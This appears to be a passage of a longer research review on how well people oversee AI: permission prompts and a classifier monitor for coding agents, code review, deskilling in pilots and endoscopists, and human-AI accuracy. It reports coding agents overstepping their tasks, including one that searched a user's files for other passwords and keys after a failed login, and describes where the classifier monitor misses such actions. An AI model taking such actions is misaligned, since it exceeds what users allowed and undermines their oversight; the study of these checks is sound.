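A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and change files, run commands and use the internet. A programmer gives it a goal, such as fixing a bug, and it plans and carries out the steps. A wrong command can delete a database as soon as it runs, whereas a wrong diagnosis does no harm until a doctor acts on it.

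Many coding agents therefore ask before they act. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, pauses in manual mode before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A permission prompt shows the user the proposed action, often as a single line of code, and the user allows or refuses it. A user may have to answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, usually in the middle of other work.

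### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of how well people answer these prompts. The company was about to replace most of the prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that checks proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It wanted to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as a typical user.

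A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

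Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop looks like the decline in attention found in other long monitoring tasks. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

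Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers caught only 5% of what the classifier missed, so they would have added almost nothing as a second check.

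### How far to trust the result

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The announcement doesn't list the commands or give the number of harmless ones the testers blocked, so readers can't calculate the testers' wrongful correction rate. The testers also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. A programmer whose own company's data is at risk would probably look harder, but would also have a deadline and a project to think about. Even if programmers in that position caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 59%.

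The classifier's 89% may not carry over to real work either. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent that oversteps in practice is usually doing something related to the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had asked for. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission.

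Outside commentators have mostly accepted the result about people. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his programming blog, Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He points out that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims. No outside team appears to have repeated the experiment.

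People did much better in the closest independent test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions. People who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

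This task was easier in some ways than the one in Anthropic's study, because more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, the prompts described them in plain English, and people had nothing else to do. But it was less clear what counted as an error. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve or reject each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have welcomed, but only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. So the study measures how well people keep an assistant to its assigned task, and is weaker evidence of whether they would notice a disaster.

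### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also had an AI model review real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, grading the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live business database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

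This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody randomly assigned sessions to the two modes. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more work that could cause serious harm, so they would look worse even if both checks were equally good. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag, and they don't show how often serious harm occurs across all sessions.

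### Why people wave through commands but reject plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole task.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, while someone who never reads them approves 100% and catches no dangerous commands. Only the planted commands showed which kind of reviewer the testers resembled.

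The 39% suggests that many users read plans and form an opinion of them, but it doesn't show that people are good at catching dangerous plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, or because it made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing.

Users see a plan before the work starts, while they are still thinking about the goal, and it usually says in ordinary language what will happen. When they are asked to approve a command, the work is already under way, and the text may not show what the command does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without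 asking, and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough (a few reports involved both). *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, similarly finds that the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on one line, gives users the least information.

How often an agent asks for approval also affects how carefully people can check its actions. Someone willing to spend 15 minutes a day on supervision can give 100 prompts nine seconds each, or five larger decisions three minutes each. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. In the paper's survey of 107 practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third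 said they had become less careful over time. These are volunteers describing their own habits, so people are probably less careful in practice. Of 16 people questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read the prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to stop the prompts.

Clicking "don't ask again" removes the check altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off the prompts or clicked that button for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do the most damage. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Many commands therefore never produce a prompt, so a catch rate measured on prompts overstates how much protection manual approval gives in practice.

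Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people supervise better when they get fewer and larger decisions, by showing the same dangerous step to some people as a prompt and to others as part of a plan. Yan's study offers some evidence that cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through, and people reviewed only the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who had answered 18 prompts, but a session of 18 prompts may be too short to tire anyone.

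A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of such actions. Yan recruited some extra people for this group alone, so the groups were not fully randomised, but the result suggests that people may put off a decision and then make it badly.

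Approving a plan also can't catch what the agent improvises later. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model trace where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error began less than a fifth of the way through the run, which favours checking early. But only 37 of the 95 began when someone set up the task or an agent chose or revised its approach, and 34 began while an agent was carrying out an action. Most of these agents were answering research questions, so most failures were wrong answers rather than damage. In a more worrying case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent that couldn't log in to a service started searching the user's files for other passwords and keys, a step no plan would have listed.

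### Reading the finished code

Programmers can also let the agent work and check the result afterward. In many software teams, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the main code. Recent experiments on this kind of review rarely report a catch rate like the one for permission prompts, but they show what affects how well reviewers catch errors.

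In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 people reviewed code and decided whether to accept a suggested revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling the revision as written by a human or by an AI made no clear difference. As with the Greek teachers, the difficulty seems to lie mostly in checking somebody else's answer, whoever wrote it.

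An AI label may still change how people read code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 practitioners reviewed four short files with planted faults while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers looked at a passage for longer when it was labelled this way, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough inspection. The researchers did not measure how many faults reviewers found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

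Experiments on security have mostly studied people who write code with an AI's help and must judge its suggestions as they go. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) summarises several. In one with 47 participants, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. A second, with 58, found only marginal differences, and in a third, with 25, the assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. These tests used older models, and the mixed results suggest that the assistant's effect depends heavily on the task. In the experiment closest to a planted-error test, researchers rigged ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure way of scrambling data, to some of their 76 participants. Warnings did not stop people from relying on the bad advice.

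Programmers can be much more demanding when the code is their own responsibility. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), experienced developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's code suggestions, and 75% said they read every line. The tools of early 2025 made a lot of mistakes, which gave people regular practice at finding them. The same developers may not read the much better code that today's tools write as closely.

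### When the code outgrows the reviewers

Suppose a team reviews 100 changes a week, 10% of them are defective, and reviewers catch 60% of the defective ones. Four defective changes get through. If agents double the team's output and both rates stay the same, eight get through. But reviewers would have half as much time for each change, and if that lowers their catch rate to 40%, 12 get through.

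Salerno and colleagues cite a field study at Microsoft in which developers who adopted coding agents merged more pull requests, and continued to do so. They also cite research in which pull requests written partly by AI went through faster, with fewer comments and reviews, than those written only by people. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI-generated code went through more rounds of human review. More rounds could mean more careful reviewers or worse code, and neither finding about review shows what share of errors reviewers catch.

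Reviewers say they are stricter with AI. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving a pull request written by AI. If some doubt remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19.4% for a person's. Yet *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the AI-generated pull requests it examined on the code-sharing site GitHub had received no review. The reviews that did take place came largely from other AI agents, and the people involved often gave the agent instructions instead of assessing its work.

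The two findings needn't conflict, since the survey covers how people review and the GitHub data show how often they do. The programmer who gave the agent its task, for example, may have read some of the unreviewed changes without leaving a record. But that programmer would then be the only human check, and may not have read the code closely. In the survey, 29.3% said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI's pull request, twice the share who said so for a person's.

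## Do reviewers lose the skill to catch errors when they stop practising?

A programmer whose agent writes all the code still has to find the bugs in it, but no longer practises by writing and fixing code. A doctor whose software points out polyps gets less practice at finding them. If people learn to spot errors by doing the work themselves, reviewers could become less skilled as AI improves.

People tend to use the word "deskilling" for three different problems. In the strict sense, it means that someone loses a skill they once had because a machine now does the task. A trainee who has always worked with the machine may never acquire the skill. Someone may also keep the skill but make less effort because they have come to expect help. They could recover as soon as they knew that no help was coming, whereas someone who has lost the skill would need retraining.

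To demonstrate deskilling, researchers would have to test the same people before and after they used the machine and make sure they tried equally hard both times, but hardly any study does this.

### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles on how well people retain skills they don't use. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then did worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training.

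People kept physical skills better than mental ones, and speed better than accuracy. Both findings seem bad for reviewers, whose work is mostly mental and depends on accuracy. But people also forgot less when they had to recognise the right answer instead of recalling it, and reviewers sometimes only have to recognise that the output in front of them looks wrong. According to earlier reviews that Arthur and colleagues summarise, the best protection against forgetting is overlearning, which means practising well beyond the point where you can do the task. A radiologist with 20 years' experience has had plenty of this practice, but the participants in most of these studies had not, since 88% of the results came from laboratories.

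*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates how quickly people lose skills that involve movement when they don't use them. People had lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

Both analyses concern people who had completely stopped practising. Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people rehearsed the skill in their heads. A reviewer who looks at 50 AI outputs a day has not stopped completely, so these rates probably overstate how fast a working reviewer's skill declines.

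### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades and still have to take over when it fails. In an experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center, published in 2014, 16 airline pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. All of them had once trained to fly by hand on basic instruments, but only two still practised it even occasionally. None practised navigating without the flight computer.

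The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact. On the approach to landing, for example, none of them strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. They had more trouble holding their speed when they had to break off a landing, which is a busy moment.

The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the computer, 15 of the 16 made at least one significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

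The researchers also made instruments fail three times, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Hidden failure | Said something was wrong | Worked out the problem | Avoided the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 13 | 4 stayed at the right altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 9 | 10 stayed on the right heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 1 avoided a stall warning |

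The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 failures but avoided the consequences of only 15. About a third of them didn't check the faulty altimeter or heading indicator against the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. They were still good at noticing that something was wrong but did badly at the reasoning that should have followed, and a test of noticing alone would have missed this weakness.

It's harder to say that automation was to blame, because nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to it. The airspeed failure also left no reliable reading anywhere in the cockpit, which might have defeated most pilots at any time. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The researchers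 think pilots keep their mental skills if they follow what the automation is doing, and lose them if they let it run. But easily distracted pilots might navigate badly during the test whatever their habits at work.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) found a loss of manual flying skill. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand, without the usual guidance. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

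The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. The NASA team counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, such as missing an altitude by more than 300 feet. *Flying the Needles* scored how far pilots strayed from the ideal path, so it could detect a slight loss of skill in a pilot who was still safe. But it compared different groups of pilots rather than the same pilots over time. Long-haul crews also make only a few flights a month, so they would get less practice at landing even without an autopilot.

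### Did AI make experienced endoscopists worse?

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy. The usual measure of a doctor's performance there is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Measuring it takes only one colonoscopy per patient, whereas researchers measure miss rates by repeating the examination. But the detection rate will also fall if fewer patients have adenomas, even if the doctor is just as skilled.

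Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began using software that marks suspected polyps on the screen, but only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

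There are several reasons to doubt that the doctors became that much worse within three months. If they did, every hospital that uses such software should worry.

No centre went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland, for example, suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many of the colonoscopies under study. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall persisted when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every other way in which waiting-list patients might differ. They also didn't know why the doctor had ordered the examination for more than a third of the patients.

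The fall also varied widely between centres. Detection fell by 12 and 8 points at the two centres that started with the highest rates and, going by the published counts, by about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A centre with an unusually high rate in one quarter will probably have a lower one in the next, even if nothing has changed.

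When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think trials of such software may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have got worse. Alternatively, the rate may have fallen because the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The secondary results are weaker too. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). If the doctors did miss more adenomas, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

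Even if the decline was real, it may not have been a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, which describes a loss of effort. To rule out a natural drift over time, they also say that the skills of doctors this experienced, with an average of 27.6 years in practice, are unlikely to change much in a few months. That is a fair point, but it also counts against deskilling. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped because a doctor who makes less effort presumably hurries.

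Sánchez's review found direct evidence of deskilling only in this one study.

### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the same question differently. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both this study and the Polish one, so this is hardly a fight between rival camps.)

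| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer, of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked without AI | On some days, while using it on others | After they had stopped using it |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
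| Less experienced doctors, before and after | Not studied | 31.9% and 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three got better.

The study found no lasting fall among the experienced doctors, but it could have missed one of three or four points. They did more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase, and the result is consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A lasting fall of six points, as in Poland, is therefore unlikely. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The group was also still learning, and its first-phase and last-phase examinations were on average about 17 months apart, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some harm from the AI.

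The Polish and Norwegian studies may disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. If AI makes doctors careless only about tiny growths, the effect would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. This would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues put more weight on the timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days when their work without it was measured, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A decline that disappears once doctors stop using AI looks more like reduced effort than lost skill. Another explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software and so kept practising. Their detection rate was 26.7% while they used it, no higher than before, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found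 its sound alerts disturbing.

In a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, doctors' detection without AI did not decline in the three years after the software arrived. According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors who already had high detection rates even improved faster, while those with low rates showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Three years is a much more realistic exposure than three months, but it also gives doctors more time to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues warn.

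The colonoscopy studies provide one uncertain sign of a short-term decline in skill and no good evidence of a permanent one. Settling the question would require randomly assigning some doctors to work with AI for months and others to work without it, and none of the three studies did this.

### Learning with the answer at hand

Experienced professionals had the skill to begin with. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people who are learning something new acquire the skill when AI helps them. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All of them could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution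 on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. (The paper gives this as 17%, but it works out at about 15%.) They were not significantly faster on the tasks, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin did not plan that comparison in advance, so it's only suggestive. A plausible reason for the gap is that programmers with AI got less practice at recognising errors. The typical programmer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, while the typical programmer without AI ran into three and had to fix them.

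Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Another four who kept asking it to find and fix their mistakes averaged 24% and took the longest. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may just have asked better questions.

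In other experiments, participants lost access to the AI partway through a session. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online and analysed results from 1,058. Some participants solved a series of problems with a chatbot that had the answers, and the others worked alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

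| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This removed many weak participants from the group without AI and hardly any from the group with it. The second experiment instead tested participants before the AI was available, and the gap was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first. This was the largest experiment, and its difference in skipping could be due to chance.

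This can't be deskilling, because adults don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without the chatbot had just had more practice, and those who had used it may have lost the will to work on problems that had been easy with its help a minute before. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately after removing the AI, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

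Using AI doesn't always weaken people's skills. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles, with a fraction of a point deducted for each hint they took from a simulated AI. Once the hints were gone, people who had been able to get them for a small deduction were as accurate as people who had never had hints, but took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to write text for them lost their gains when it was gone.

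Some evidence from medical training is also encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and reported better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are far too few for a firm conclusion. But software that marks polyps also shows beginners what polyps look like, so it may teach them more than software that produces finished work.

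### Is error-spotting one of the skills that fade?

Nobody seems to have tested reviewers on planted errors before and after a year of working with AI, so any answer has to come from studies of related skills.

People who once learned well how to notice that something looks wrong seem to keep that ability fairly well. The 747 pilots noticed nearly every failed instrument, and the experienced Norwegian doctors found about as many polyps after using AI as before. The ability to work out *what* is wrong seems to fade more easily. The pilots had trouble doing this, and people in Arthur and colleagues' analysis lost this kind of mental skill faster than physical skills. Reviewers need this second ability to catch any error they can't see at a glance, such as an emissions figure that breaks an accounting rule or a plausible diagnosis that doesn't fit the patient's history.

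People who stop using a skill completely can lose a substantial part of it within six months to a year. Reviewers who keep checking AI output should lose it more slowly, but how much practice they get depends on how often the AI is wrong. Someone who reviews 50 outputs a day from a system that errs 10% of the time encounters about five errors a day. If the error rate falls to 1%, they encounter one every two days. If they catch half of those, they notice about one error a week, which may be too little practice to maintain the skill.

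The risk is probably greatest for people who start their careers with AI. A senior programmer who stops writing code still has years of experience fixing bugs, but a junior one who has always handed errors back to the assistant may never have learned to recognise them. A test that compares programmers' skill before and after they used AI would not detect this gap, because it only measures the loss of skills they already had.

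## Is a person with an AI more accurate than either alone?

People miss many of an AI system's errors, but the system can also prevent some of theirs. To find out whether the two should work together, researchers compare the pair either with the same person working without AI or with whichever of the two does better alone. The second baseline is harder to beat. A pair that beats it has what researchers call synergy or complementarity, usually defined as a lower average error than either the person or the AI alone (*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026).

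A person with an AI can easily be more accurate than the person alone but much less accurate than the AI alone. If AI help raises a person's accuracy from 70% to 80%, but the AI alone is right 90% of the time, the pair makes twice as many errors as the AI would. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2024 trial. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it had 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

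If the law or safety requires a person to make the decision, an organisation needs to know whether the person is more accurate with the AI than without it. Otherwise, it also needs to know whether the person or the AI alone would be more accurate than the two together.

### What the reviews of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

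The outcome depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Pairs also lost accuracy when they had to choose between fixed options, as most reviewers do. They seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image, but there were few such results, and the gain could be due to chance.

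The same team has since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, extracts their results and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, while the earlier analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Its October 2026 version has 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern is the same. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

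Only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence. It falls to 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents also did nearly all the reading. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from another company checked 30 more and found no wrong numbers. These checks are too small to rule out errors. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of medical studies, also found that clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone.

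Results vary widely around the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no clear effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. The harder baseline is also slightly unfair when the person and the AI are equally good, because one will usually score higher by luck, and researchers then compare the pair with that score. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that many experiments give people no real chance to learn how to work with the AI. People who use the same system for months might do better.

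### Different errors, and knowing who is right

A pair can beat both of its members only if each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *x* the share of cases in which only the person would be right, and *y* the share in which only the AI would be. Suppose the person has the final say, sticks to their own right answer in a share *k* of the first group, and wrongly overrides the AI in a share *j* of the second. The pair's accuracy is then

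*a* + *x* · *k* − *y* · *j*

The pair beats the AI if *x* · *k* is larger than *y* · *j*, which is another form of the condition for review to help. The pair beats the person if *y* · (1 − *j*) is larger than *x* · (1 − *k*), that is, if the person accepts more good corrections than bad ones. To beat both, the person must be able to tell who is right when the two disagree.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that kept the set-up and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. The last row of the table is an estimate of how accurate someone would be if they always picked the right answer when the person, the AI or both had it. The estimate assumes that the person's errors and the AI's were unrelated.

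| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 88% | 95% |

The pair gained nine of the 14 points available with the birds. It could in theory have gained 15 points over the AI with the hotel reviews, but it lost four. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. But the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems the researchers analysed, so a simpler explanation may be that people favour their own opinion, which does little harm if they are usually right.

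A perfect judge's accuracy also includes lucky guesses. If coin flips replaced the person's answers in the hotel task, that accuracy would fall only from 88% to 86.5%. The people knew little that the AI did not, so most of the apparent room for improvement came from luck.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) looked for such opportunities in 3,957 items from tasks relevant to AI safety. The AI was right on 65.3% of them. Committees of people working without AI were right on a further 12.7%, so always choosing whichever answer was right would have given 78.0% accuracy. Pairing Claude Sonnet or Gemini with people offered more room for improvement than pairing the two models with each other, which suggests that an AI's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another AI's. But the methods the researchers tested did not consistently achieve the potential gain. People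 corrected fewer of the AI's errors when they saw its help.

### Why accurate advice may not help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how experts go wrong. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, an image classifier described in 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when both were judged against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

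The AI's estimates did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although the clinical history did. The radiologists did take these estimates into account, moving their own 18% closer to the AI's. They became more accurate when the AI estimated a very low chance of disease but less accurate when its estimate was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own even though both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers estimated both mistakes with a formula that uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a patient has the disease. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The radiologists behaved roughly as if

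log-odds with AI = 0.26 · (the AI's evidence) + 0.88 · (log-odds without AI)

where the AI's evidence is the difference between its log-odds and those of an average patient. Someone combining two independent opinions correctly would give each a weight of 1.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above the 10% average, a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will become more confident, and the formula gives about 50%. But the AI probably noticed the same shadow, so its lower estimate gives the radiologist little reason to raise theirs and may even be a reason to lower it. In the experiment, when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although they should have lowered them.

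The harm came from radiologists counting the same evidence twice. Giving the AI too little weight would not by itself make them less accurate, since even a small adjustment in the right direction helps.

Other professionals also give AI too little weight. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, showed 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection, followed by a test result. They told some doctors that the result came from an AI and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick, a common urine test. The doctors changed their minds 41% less in response to the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that was 95% sure. When the AI was very confident, the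 fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, mainly because they overestimated their own knowledge.

This is consistent with the evidence that people follow wrong AI advice, because someone who can't tell good advice from bad will accept some of the bad and reject some of the good.

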